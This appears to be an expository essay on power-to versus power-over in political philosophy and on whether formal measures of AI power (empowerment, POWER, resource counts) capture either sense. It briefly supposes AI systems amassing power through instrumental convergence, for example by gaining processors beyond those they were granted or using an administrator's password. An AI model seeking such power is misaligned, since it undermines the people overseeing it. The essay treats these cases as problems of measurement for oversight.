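# Power-to and power-over, and which of them formal measures of AI power capture

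## The two senses of power and the formal tools used to measure it

Power has two main senses in social and political philosophy. Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes, whether or not those outcomes involve other people. Power-over is an agent's capacity to determine what another agent does or can do. A person alone on an island who can build a shelter has power-to but not power-over. If another person arrives and she can make him collect firewood, she also has power-over.

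Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) wanted a measure of power that a computer could calculate, and they built their measures from the mathematics of decisions and communication. It is not obvious how these measures relate to the philosophers' two senses of power, partly because philosophers disagree about how the two senses relate to each other.

### Power as capacity and power as relation

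Both ideas are old, and Thomas Hobbes described a version of each. In *Of Man*, the first part of his *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Hobbes sorted these means into natural ones, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, and instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or by luck and then use to acquire more. The definition doesn't mention other people, but Hobbes counted them among the means. Having servants is power, and so is having friends, "for they are strengths united". Riches are power when their owner is generous, because generosity brings friends and servants, but a miser's riches only attract envy.

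Eleven years earlier, in the *Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes had defined power differently. He argued that because one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. By this definition, two equally strong castaways who oppose each other have no power, even if both are good at building shelters. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, cites the passage as an early expression of the view that power is a relation between agents. That seems right, though Hobbes's excess only compares strengths, and one person can be stronger than another without getting him to do anything.

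Abizadeh treats Peter Morriss's account as the model modern statement of power-to. Morriss defines power as a capacity "to effect outcomes (states of affairs)". This definition fits the word's etymology. Hanna Pitkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), pointed out that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

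In this literature, to "effect" an outcome means more than to "cause" it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what one might want. His test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. In his example, an aspiring leader orders her would-be subjects to march, and they loudly refuse. She caused the refusal but did not exercise power in getting it, because she did not want it. A person can therefore make a large difference to the world and still have little power in this sense, if the differences she makes are never the ones she wants.

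The standard text on power-over is *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl began with a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at an intersection where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers, because they would not have turned without the order. Dahl therefore proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do ...".

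He then turned this into arithmetic, which makes him an ancestor of the AI researchers as well as of the political scientists. Take one response by B and two probabilities: p1, the chance that B responds in that way if A performs some act, and p2, the chance that B does so if A does not. The amount of A's power over B is

M = p1 − p2.

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The professor's power over Jones's reading, M, is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the professor could only make a polite request, which would leave the chance at 1 in 100, M would be zero.

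M can also be negative. Dahl imagined a father whose son reliably responds to requests to stay home and mow the lawn by going swimming. Dahl was willing to call this "negative power", though he admitted that people do not ordinarily think of such control as power. He also noted that M does not depend on what A intends. In this case his measure differs from Abizadeh's test, at least if the father has not noticed the pattern, because a father who had noticed could get his way by asking for the opposite of what he wanted.

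Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. Timing matters because it can change who appears to hold power. A company president whose every announcement wins instant compliance looks powerful, but less so if the head of sales proposed each policy to him first.

Dahl's definition of power-over covers what B does, while a wider definition also covers what B can do. For example, a castaway who burns the only boat changes her companion's options even if he had no plan to sail. Neither definition implies wrongdoing. Abizadeh stresses that people may welcome or benefit from the power others have over them.

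The contrast in the island example is clear only because no one else is on the island. Abizadeh observes that in a society, even a person's power to lift a boulder depends partly on other people being disposed not to stop them, since the boulder may be somebody's property. Most actual power-to therefore depends partly on other people. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether power-over is just one kind of power-to.

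### Why AI researchers want a number

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting a formal measure of power. The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents that pursue their objectives optimally to acquire power whatever those objectives are, much as money is useful to people with very different plans. Recognising an AI that is amassing power requires a way to measure power. The second is gradual disempowerment, the worry that as people hand tasks to AI systems, human control will erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable. Noticing that erosion requires tracking how much power people still have.

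Worries about power-to and power-over concern different parties, and one kind of power can increase without the other. An AI could become much better at designing proteins without anyone losing control of anything. A hospital's staff could also lose their say over its schedules to software that has not improved in years. A measure that rises in the protein case and stays flat in the hospital case would be more useful for worries about power-to than for worries about power-over.

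Dahl warned long ago against trying to measure power with a single number. He compared his own power to get ten students to come to a Friday examination with the New Haven police department's power to stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without deciding how to make the two cases comparable, because there was no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability on a single scale. Anyone who scores the power of an AI has to make a similar decision, usually through their choice of mathematics.

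### A dial with two positions

Suppose an agent controls a heater with a dial that has two positions, off and on. The mechanism sometimes slips, so the dial lands where the agent aims it nine times in ten and on the other position one time in ten.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, as far as the model goes. There are two states here, dial off and dial on. An *action* is something the agent can choose at each step, in this case aiming for off or aiming for on. The *transition kernel* is the table of probabilities that fixes which state follows each state and action:

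| Action | Dial lands on off | Dial lands on on |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for off | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Aim for on | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In general, the kernel needs a separate row for every state-action pair. This one needs only two rows because the dial's next position doesn't depend on its current one.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always aim for 'on'" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". To define which policies are good, the modeller adds a *reward*, a number the agent receives at each step. An agent who wants warmth might get 1 whenever the dial lands on "on" and 0 otherwise. For an agent who wants the room cold, the modeller would swap the two numbers. The *discount factor*, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full at the first step, for 0.9 of its size at the second and 0.81 at the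 third.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. Under "always aim for on", the warmth-seeker expects 0.9 at every step, so the value is

0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Choosing by coin toss gives 5, and always aiming for off gives 1. The best achievable figure, 9, is the *optimal value*. The states, actions, kernel, reward and discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It models one agent whose actions move the world between states with given probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

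Instead of rewards, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express goals as conditions that a whole run of states, a *trajectory*, either satisfies or fails, such as never entering a certain room. For the dial, one such goal could be that the heater comes on at least once in the next three steps. An agent who always aims for "on" fails only if the mechanism slips three times in a row, so she succeeds with probability 0.999.

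Suppose a second person holds a latch, and the first agent can't move the dial while the latch is shut. The next state then depends on both people's actions, and the model becomes a *Markov game*, an MDP with several agents. Its kernel gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and one action from each player. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' setup, the players are a human and a robot who act at the same time.

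If the latch-holder's policy is fixed, the game reduces to an MDP for the agent at the dial. The modeller averages the transition probabilities over the latch-holder's actions, weighting each action by its probability. If the dial is off and the latch-holder shuts the latch at random half the time, aiming for on succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and aiming for off lets the dial slip to on with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

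### Measuring influence in bits

Value depends on what the agent wants. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, supplies a way to describe an agent's influence that leaves wants out. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. Once an observer knows where the agent aimed, the dial's two possible positions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

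*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose again that there is no latch, and that the agent picks her aim by tossing a coin. Before seeing her aim, an observer has the full 1 bit of uncertainty about where the dial will land. Seeing it leaves 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between action and next state is about 0.53 bits. If the agent always aims for on, the mutual information is zero, because the observer already knows her aim and learns nothing by seeing it.

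A score of zero seems wrong for the warmth-seeker, who is getting the best results the dial allows. *Channel capacity* avoids this problem. A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with given probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce. With actions as inputs and next states as outputs, the slipping dial has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, which the coin-tossing policy attains. The warmth-seeker's dial has this capacity even if she never tosses a coin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state explicitly that the maximising policy is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour; an agent determined to pursue one goal acts quite differently.

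The dial's capacity would be 1 bit if it never slipped and zero if it landed at random. The capacity falls to about 0.17 bits when the latch-holder shuts the latch half the time, and to zero when the latch-holder always keeps it shut.

Suppose somebody wires the dial backwards, so that it lands on the wrong position nine times in ten. The capacity is still 0.53 bits, because the output tracks the input as closely as before. The expected value depends on whether the agent knows about the wiring. If she does, she aims for "off" to get warmth, and her expected value is still 9. If she doesn't, she keeps aiming for "on", and it falls to 1. Dahl's M goes from 0.8 to −0.8 if the act is aiming for "on" and the response is the dial landing on "on".

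Dahl would have objected to that last calculation because a dial is not a person. He granted that people commonly speak of power over animals and objects, but he stipulated that his own definition covered only relations among people. The subtraction doesn't depend on that restriction, so it can be done for a dial as well as for a student.

The AI measures combine these same parts in different ways. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the states that follow. Attainable utility is the value an agent could achieve for a given goal, and a related measure, POWER, averages optimal value over many possible goals. Individual human power scores how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably. Since the states in any of these models may describe people as well as objects, an agent's score could in principle reflect what it can do to objects, what it can get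 people to do, or both. This raises the question of whether the measures score power-to, power-over, both or neither.

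## Why power differs from its use and from the resources behind it

Power-to and power-over are both capacities, and people often confuse a capacity with its use or with the resources or features that make it possible, which are easier to observe. The political philosopher Peter Morriss treated each confusion as a fallacy in his book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987; second edition 2002), drawing on a distinction that the philosopher Anthony Kenny had made in the 1970s. If Morriss was right, a measure that scored only what an agent does, or only what it owns, would not measure power.

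### Kenny's car

Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, explains the distinction with his car, which can slow down when he touches the foot brake. The car is the *possessor* of that ability. It *exercises* the ability each time it slows, but still has it while the driver is accelerating. The *vehicle* of the ability is the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it, in this case the brake mechanism. A mechanic could remove the brakes and weigh them, but the ability to slow down has no weight or location.

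Kenny thinks philosophers have always been tempted to reduce abilities to something more tangible. David Hume reduced powers to their exercises, calling the distinction between the two frivolous. René Descartes reduced the powers of bodies to their vehicles by identifying those powers with the bodies' geometrical properties. Kenny argues that behaviourism repeats Hume's mistake by reducing the mind to behaviour, and that materialism repeats Descartes's by reducing it to the brain. One can accept the distinction for cars and castaways without accepting his argument about the mind.

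An ability in this sense is much like a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities compares a person who can raise her arm but doesn't to a glass that is fragile but hasn't broken. The philosopher Simon Kittle points out that "this lump of salt is disposed to dissolve in water" doesn't pick out a single disposition until we specify the temperature and pressure. On his account, a disposition or ability consists of a stimulus (someone drops the salt in water), a manifestation (it dissolves) and a set of circumstances (standard temperature and pressure), so changing the circumstances gives a different disposition, even for the same lump.

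Human abilities also differ from solubility in that they are usually *two-way powers*, an idea the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power: A Radical View*, takes from Kenny. An agent may choose not to exercise a two-way power even when every external condition is right. Some human powers aren't two-way, such as understanding a language one knows, which a person can't help doing on hearing it. But most of the powers that matter in politics are, so they may go unused because the conditions are missing or because the agent prefers not to use them.

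Knowing that something has a power can be useful even when it doesn't explain the power's effects. Some social scientists have doubted that power is worth studying. The sociologist Bruno Latour wanted to abandon the notion because it merely summarises the obedience that needs explaining, and the political scientist James March called power a disappointing concept. Lukes considers the charge that "power" is as empty as the explanation given by Molière's comic doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the effect. But someone who knows only that opium causes sleep knows enough not to take it before driving. Lukes makes a similar point about people, who plan by rough mental maps of what others could do for them or to them. To find out *why* opium causes sleep, one has to study the drug's chemistry, which is the vehicle of its power.

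### When nobody uses the power

The *exercise fallacy* is the mistake of equating power with its use. Lukes accuses Dahl and like-minded political scientists of this because they equated power with success in decision-making. The charge fits their research better than it fits Dahl's definition, which concerns what A *can* get B to do. Lukes admits that the original version of his own essay was similarly narrow, dealing only with the exercise of power.

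A small committee illustrates the problem with measuring power by counting victories. Five people vote on whether to open the town library on Sundays, and the proposal needs three votes. One member, Marta, wants it to pass. Suppose for now that the 16 ways the other four can vote are equally likely. If Marta stays at home, the proposal passes when at least three of the others support it, which happens in 5 of the 16 cases. If she votes for it, it needs only two other supporters and passes in 11 cases.

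The political theorist Brian Barry called these quantities *luck* and *decisiveness* (Lukes and Haglund 2005, *Power and Luck*). Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, which is 5/16 for Marta. Decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability, which is 6/16 for her. This is the same subtraction as Dahl's, applied to a committee's decision instead of one person's response.

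The figures change a great deal if Marta's colleagues lean one way or the other:

| Chance that each colleague votes yes | Chance of passing without Marta | Chance of passing with Marta | Marta's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.948 | 0.996 | 0.049 |

Marta's vote makes the same small difference in both committees. Her success rate rises from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent only because the other four members' preferences are different. A researcher who counted victories would therefore wrongly call her almost powerless among hostile colleagues and almost all-powerful among friendly ones. Lukes and Haglund give the example of Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier, but not more powerful.

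Decisiveness can't be the whole of power either, since it also varies with the colleagues' opinions. Barry therefore tied power to the range of opposition an actor could overcome. The political scientist Keith Dowding turned this into a probability. In his definition, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, an actor's power is the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what everybody else wants. If the 16 divisions count equally, every member of the committee has a power of 11/16, whatever the others currently think.

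Oddly, Dowding's definition also counts successes that would have happened anyway, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow gets a score of 1. Barry avoids this by defining power as an ability to *change* outcomes.

Morriss asked what people want the concept of power for, and his answers show why unused power has to count. One use is practical. Barry had remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe, and someone choosing whom to bribe cares about what an official could do next month, whether or not she has done it before. Another use is moral, because people can escape blame for a harm by showing they had no power to prevent it. If power existed only while someone was using it, every bystander who did nothing would have that excuse.

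Lukes thinks Morriss should have taken the moral point further. In his example, many people in large cities can't find decent housing they can afford. Much of the problem is the unplanned result of lenders, developers, home-buyers and others pursuing their own interests. But when particular politicians could remedy it and don't, Lukes counts them as powerful because they are responsible for failing to act.

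Restraint can even be a sign of power. Lukes and Haglund cite the United States under George W. Bush, which declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and stayed out of the International Criminal Court. A weaker country might have had to join.

It is harder to tell power held in reserve from power that isn't there. Dowding argues that business owners in capitalist democracies benefit from what he calls *systematic luck*. Electoral pressures keep governments from moving towards socialism, so the owners get what they want without acting. To find out whether they are also powerful, he would ask whether they could respond if somebody challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that owners constrain politicians simply by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave. The owners don't have to intervene, or even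 intend any political effect.

Both sides accept that power can exist while nobody is exercising it. They disagree about whether its holder must be able to use it deliberately. A measure of what an agent could get by deliberate action therefore fits Dowding's view, and leaves out any influence the agent has just by carrying on as normal.

Records of use are still good evidence of power. Kenny, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, distinguishes *symptoms* from *criteria*. A red sky at night may be a symptom of good weather the next day, because people have observed that one tends to follow the other. Sunshine the next day is a criterion, because anyone who understands the phrase "good weather" knows that sunshine counts as good weather. Singing "Adeste Fideles" from memory is likewise a criterion for knowing the hymn, although a person can know it for years without singing it.

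A successful use of power is evidence that the agent has it. If Marta persuades three hostile colleagues, that is a strong reason to believe she had the power to do so. A record with no such successes is much weaker evidence that an agent lacks power, because the agent may have been able to act but not done so.

### The alcohol in the whisky

The *vehicle fallacy* is the mistake of equating power with the resources or features that give rise to it. The usual example is whisky, which can intoxicate people because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power. A laboratory can measure the alcohol content without anyone drinking the whisky, but the power to intoxicate concerns what would happen to someone who drank it.

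In practice, alcohol content is a good guide to how intoxicating a drink is, because more alcohol reliably means more intoxication. It is less reliable in more complicated comparisons. A 25-millilitre measure of 40 per cent whisky contains 10 millilitres of alcohol, while a 175-millilitre glass of 12 per cent wine contains 21, so the wine will probably have more effect even though the whisky is more than three times as strong. The effect also depends partly on the drinker, which no analysis of the drink would reveal. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, notes that a first drink may affect alcoholics especially strongly.

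Wealth and weapons are even less closely tied to power. Lukes says that sociologists commit the vehicle fallacy when they equate power with wealth or status, and that military analysts do so when they equate it with forces and weapons. His examples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had military superiority but lacked the power it expected to have. An army that could win any open battle may still be unable to make a population accept a government.

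### Dowding's defence of resource counts

Dowding argues that measuring power by resources isn't necessarily a fallacy. Solubility shows how he could be right. "Soluble" means roughly "would dissolve in water", which says nothing about molecules. But chemists have learned which molecular structures make substances dissolve, and a chemist who predicts from a powder's structure that it will dissolve hasn't misunderstood the word. Two descriptions can differ in meaning and still have the same *extension*, meaning that they apply to exactly the same things. So a measure of resources can be a measure of power even if "power" doesn't mean "resources".

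This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the difference in meaning settles the matter. Morriss's complaint also requires that some agents have the resources without the power, or the power without the resources. Vietnam looks like such a case.

Solubility also supports Dowding's case less than it appears to. Table salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but salt separates into charged ions, while sugar molecules stay whole and form weak bonds with the water. Nobody could have listed the structures that make things soluble without first finding out which things dissolve. The structural test therefore depends on the dispositional idea, and it also holds only under stated conditions.

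Dowding accepts the point about conditions and says a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. He even considers a divine agent who sometimes interferes with the result. He says the analyst should then either work out when the interference happens or treat it as random and assign it a probability.

Dowding argues in his 2008 article that the vehicle fallacy isn't a fallacy if researchers measure resources *relationally*, in comparison with what other people have. His example is money, whose power depends on its distribution. Suppose two people bid for a house, one with £300,000 and the other with £250,000. If a windfall doubles both fortunes, the richer bidder has twice as much money but the same power to win the house. If the windfall doubles only her rival's fortune, she loses the house even though she has as much money as before.

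The power that a block of votes gives its holder also depends on who holds the other votes. A shareholder with 40 per cent of the votes in a company can't win if one other person holds the remaining 60 per cent and opposes her. If 60 people hold 1 per cent each, she needs only 11 of them for a majority, and she would almost always get them if each decided by tossing a coin.

Dowding concludes that strategic considerations belong to the very essence of the concept of power. To work out what a shareholder can do with 40 per cent of the votes, one must know who holds the rest and how they are likely to vote. Someone who has recorded every shareholder's stake, the voting rules and the likely alliances can work out which votes the large shareholder could win, which amounts to calculating what she could bring about. Resource measures are therefore defensible, but only when they count more than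 her own stake. Morriss and Dowding are closer than the article's subtitle, *The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy*, suggests, because neither would accept the 40 per cent figure alone as a measure of her power.

Torsten Menge (2018) is more sceptical. He argues that no theory could ground power in a stable structure or mechanism that would let it help explain events in a wide range of cases. On his view, access to resources doesn't identify a stable capacity. The shareholder example gives some support to this, since the same stake can give close to full control of one company and almost no control of another.

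In the new edition of *Rational Choice and Political Power*, Dowding went further and argued that nobody needs a formal definition of power. Pamela Pansardi (2021) replied that political scientists do need a concept of power, and that an account of power resources can't replace it. Even choosing what to list as a resource requires some idea of power. Money, votes and weapons belong on the list because they can help their owners bring things about, while shoe size almost never does. What belongs on the list also changes over time. A copied key, for example, stops being a resource when somebody changes the lock.

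Dowding may disagree less here than the exchange suggests. In *Power: ambiguous not vague*, Dowding says that the concept of power is neither vague nor incoherent and that it has a simple underlying sense. If so, we could use that sense to decide what counts as a resource, even without a formal definition.

### Ability and ableness

If power depends so much on circumstances, anyone who attributes it to an agent has to decide which circumstances to assume. Morriss separated *ability*, what an agent can do under suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what it can do as things now stand. Suppose one of the castaways is an experienced sailor and the other burns the only boat. The sailor still has the ability to sail, but she has lost the ableness. If another boat drifted ashore, she would regain the ableness without having learned anything.

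Whether ability or ableness matters depends on why someone is asking. A captain hiring a crew wants to know about ability, because the captain will supply the boat, while a coastguard deciding whether to send a rescue ship wants to know about ableness. Lukes makes a related point that people need to know an official's formal powers, but also what she can really do for them or to them, given her situation and character, and what she might do in unexpected circumstances.

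Ableness seems especially important for Morriss's remaining use of the concept of power, judging societies. He thought it counted against a society if its members would have more power under different arrangements, even if no one was to blame for their lack of it. People who go hungry because they can't afford food have the ability, though not the ableness, to eat, and having that ability doesn't excuse the arrangements that leave them hungry.

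The line between ability and ableness isn't sharp. On Kittle's account, each set of circumstances defines its own ability, so there are many positions between "under suitable conditions" and "exactly as things are". The sailor can sail if she has a boat, but she may not be able to sail in a storm or with a companion who keeps trying to burn it.

Assuming that *everything* stays as it is would also be a mistake. If the present circumstances include the sailor's own decision to stay ashore, then she can't sail today, and her ableness covers only what she is actually going to do. That would repeat the exercise fallacy. Even ableness has to leave the agent's own choices open, and it is less clear how to treat other people's choices.

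### The pivotal voter

A *pivotal* voter is one whose vote decides the result, given how everyone else votes. The other four members of the library committee can vote in 16 ways, and Marta is pivotal in the 6 where they split two against two. Voting theorists use cases like these to measure voting power. As Beisbart and Bovens reconstruct it, the reasoning behind the standard index, the Banzhaf measure, starts from the idea that a voter's power is the extent to which her vote can make a difference to the outcome. They say it is agreed that "can" here means ableness in Morriss's sense.

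Barry also held that a pivotal voter has power as ableness but not as ability. This seems plausible at first. Every member of the committee has one vote, so their abilities are equal. But as things stand, Marta can settle the question if the other four are evenly split and can't if they all agree.

Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argues that the pivotal voter has neither ableness nor ability, because she is pivotal only when the members' preferences happen to line up in a certain way. On his view, each member has only a resource, a vote, which can be very effective under certain conditions. The pivotal voter's power also depends on her realising that those conditions hold. Dowding concludes that the literature on power indices needs modifying.

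Knowledge matters most when votes are open to bargaining. Suppose Marta cares a little about Sunday opening and a great deal about repairing the library's roof. If she knows the others are split, she can offer her vote to whichever side promises to repair the roof. Without knowing this, she'll vote for Sunday opening and won't mention the roof.

Dowding's argument is convincing for the roof but less so for Sunday opening. When the other four are split, the library opens on Sundays if Marta votes yes and stays closed if she votes no, whether or not she knows her vote is decisive. She therefore passes Abizadeh's test, which is whether the outcome would come about if she favoured it. Ignorance mattered more with the heater dial, because an agent who didn't know the wiring was reversed would turn the dial the wrong way. Ignorance seems to take away an agent's ableness only when it would stop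 her from choosing an act that works.

The order of voting can matter too. Dowding's 2008 article mentions studies of US state supreme courts in which decisions went with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. Dowding also discusses a proposal by Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler to locate power in the *game form*, the rules of a game before anyone has specified what the players want. He would identify resources with those rules and treat how preferences turn out as luck.

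Dowding thinks Morriss's logical distinction breaks down, but that a similar normative distinction is important for understanding power and liberty. His challenge means that any calculation of power has to make some assumption about other people's behaviour. If Marta's four colleagues are certain to split two against two, her vote decides the result every time. If all 16 ways they could vote are equally likely, it decides the result 37.5 per cent of the time, and if they are certain to vote the same way, it never does.

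### Counting an AI's processors, money and copies

These arguments suggest three tests for any measure of power:

1. Does it score power that nobody is using?
2. Does it score the outcomes an agent could bring about, and not the stocks it holds?
3. Does it score ability or ableness?

The simplest measures of an AI's power only count resources, such as its computing power, the money it controls or the number of copies of it running. Empowerment and POWER are better placed to distinguish power from its use and from the resources behind it, because both consider what could follow from an agent's actions.

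Resource counts capture unused power fairly well, because idle processors and unspent money appear in the totals. The number of running copies captures it less well, because an AI that could start a thousand copies within a minute but has started only one scores one. All three counts also miss unused power that doesn't come from these resources, such as the power an AI would get from knowing an administrator's password.

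More resources don't always give an AI more power. A thousand copies of an AI that can each design an experiment won't complete more experiments than ten copies if they all share a laboratory that can run only ten at a time. The copies may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them checking a proof might find few errors that one would miss. An AI with a million dollars in an account can buy only what a person approves if that person must sign for every payment.

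Total computing power, like the house bidders' bank balances, is a poor measure of power because the outcome also depends on what rivals have. If one AI is searching a network for weaknesses while another defends it, and both receive ten times as many processors, the attacker's total rises tenfold but its chance of breaking in might stay the same. Dowding would instead compare the attacker's computing power with the defender's. That ratio would probably predict the result better than the total does, but only for this contest. An AI that outmatches every network defence could still be poor at winning contracts or running a factory, so anyone measuring its overall power has to decide which of these abilities to count.

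On the third test, a count is ambiguous until someone states the assumptions behind it. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 processors and an AI has permission to use 8 of them. An operator scheduling tomorrow's work should count 8, the number the AI can currently use. Someone planning for a security failure should count all 1,000, or more if the failure would also give the AI access to other data centres.

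Even the figure of 8 may understate the AI's ableness. If the administrator would grant access to the other 992 processors on request, the AI could soon be using all of them. An inventory of processors contains no information about how the administrator would respond.

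## Is power over people a kind of power to bring about outcomes?

A person's power to bring about outcomes often depends on how other people will respond. Philosophers draw different conclusions from this about how power-to relates to power-over. Some treat power over people as one kind of power to bring about outcomes. Others think that, in social life, every power to bring something about is power over somebody. Pansardi has argued that "power-to" and "power-over" describe the same facts.

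### Another person's action as an outcome

The argument for making power-over a species of power-to is short. Suppose a harbour master can get a captain to move his ship. Then there is an outcome she can bring about, namely the captain's moving his ship. It differs from the outcomes a lone castaway can bring about only because it consists of somebody else's action. In general:

A has power over B with respect to x if and only if A has the power to bring it about that B does x.

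Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, reaches the same conclusion from the word "can". It means "has the power to", so Dahl's definition, which refers to what A *can* get B to do, already contains power-to. Parietti credits the point to Morriss, and before him to Pitkin. He adds that power over another person isn't power at all unless it is a power to do, obtain or hinder something. Parietti notes that Lukes, who at first resisted giving power-to priority, later accepted it but remained more interested in the "sub-concept" of power-over.

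Parietti also thinks the grammatical point shows that Dahl's definition is circular, because it uses "can" to explain power. That is a fair complaint if Dahl was defining power in general, but using "can" seems harmless if he was defining only power over people. Similarly, defining a square as a rectangle with equal sides isn't circular, as long as we can explain separately what a rectangle is. Abizadeh's test offers a separate explanation of power-to, in terms of whether an outcome *would* come about if the agent favoured it.

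*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* (2018) defines power in a way that makes power over people a kind of power to bring about outcomes. Agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and the outcomes include the shaping of social relations. Determining whether something occurs is a fairly demanding requirement. A harbour master who can get a captain to leave, but can't get him to stay when he wants to go, has less power over whether the captain leaves than one who can do both.

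Dowding, as quoted by Lukes and Haglund, defines *outcome power* as an actor's ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes. He defines *social power* as the ability to do so by deliberately changing other actors' incentive structures, which makes it a kind of outcome power. An incentive structure is roughly the costs and benefits someone faces in choosing what to do. Suppose the captain's berth is worth £300 a day to him. If the harbour master can fine him £500 a day for staying, she has social power, because the fine makes leaving the better choice. If she can't fine him but has a tug that can tow the ship away, she has outcome power, because she can clear the berth without changing his incentives.

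Dowding separates outcome power from social power, so he can say that some people lack outcome power even though nobody is using social power against them. For example, a village may fail to dig a well that every household wants because each household waits for the others to start. Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that whenever people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them.

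Lukes and Haglund object to the word "deliberately". They argue that powerful people often make it harder for others to organise, whether or not they plan to. In one of their examples, from the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white workers from joining black workers against mining companies. Dowding could say that any company that hadn't encouraged those attitudes was merely lucky. But looking only for deliberate acts would leave out much of the reason the miners lost. The objection concerns where to draw the boundary of power-over. Power-over could still be a species of power-to, because unplanned influence could also be a kind of power-to if we understood "bring about" broadly enough.

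### All social power as power over others

People who instead treat power-to as a kind of power-over usually limit the claim to *social* power, so they needn't say that a castaway's ability to build a shelter is power over someone. Abizadeh places Michel Foucault in this tradition. Foucault contrasted power with mere capacity and said that power involves relations between individuals. On his view, we can speak of the power of laws, institutions or ideologies only insofar as we suppose that some people exercise power over others.

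This is more plausible given how much ordinary abilities depend on other people. In Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975), Friday returns home and tells the islanders that people in England can live indoors only if they can pay someone. The islanders wonder whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts. Friday explains that the land belongs to the lords of the land, so nobody else may build on it.

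An English tenant's power to live indoors therefore depends on a landlord who accepts her rent, neighbours who respect her lease and officials who would enforce it. A defender of the reduction could describe this power as power over all these people. For instance, she gets the landlord to hand over the keys by paying the rent.

A person can depend on others without having power over them. A tenant needs her neighbours not to move into her home while she is at work, but she may have no influence over whether they do. If they stay out because they are honest, she keeps her home without having done anything to make them honest. Someone who reduces all power to bring about outcomes to power over people would have to say that she has power over everybody who helps her or leaves her alone. "Power over" would then no longer mean a capacity to determine what someone does.

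### Pansardi's exchange with Morriss

Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that power-to and power-over are two aspects of a single concept, social power, and doesn't reduce either to the other. Philosophers commonly treat power-over as a relation between people and power-to as a disposition, but she argues that power-to refers to social relations too, so both phrases describe the same category of social facts. Her key claim, quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, is that both consist in changing someone else's incentive structure and obtaining a specific outcome. When the harbour master fines the captain, we can say she has power over him or the power to clear the berth, depending on which part of the episode interests us.

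This describes the fine well, but it is less convincing about the capacities behind it, because power over the captain can disappear while the power to clear the berth remains. Suppose the captain becomes so rich that he ignores every fine, and the harbour master buys a tug. She can no longer get him to move his ship, but she can clear the berth as easily as before. Pansardi could answer that the tug works only because other people, such as its crew and the police, cooperate. That seems true, but those are relations with different people, and the harbour master has still lost her power over the captain.

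Pansardi also tries to show that Dowding's outcome power is equivalent to social power. Dowding's measure lets everybody else's preferences vary, from which Pansardi infers that a powerful actor must be able to override those preferences.

Marta's committee is a counterexample if "social power" keeps Dowding's meaning. When her four colleagues split two against two over Sunday opening, her vote passes the proposal against the wishes of two of them. She overrides their preferences in the sense that they lose, but she doesn't change their incentives, and both vote as they had planned.

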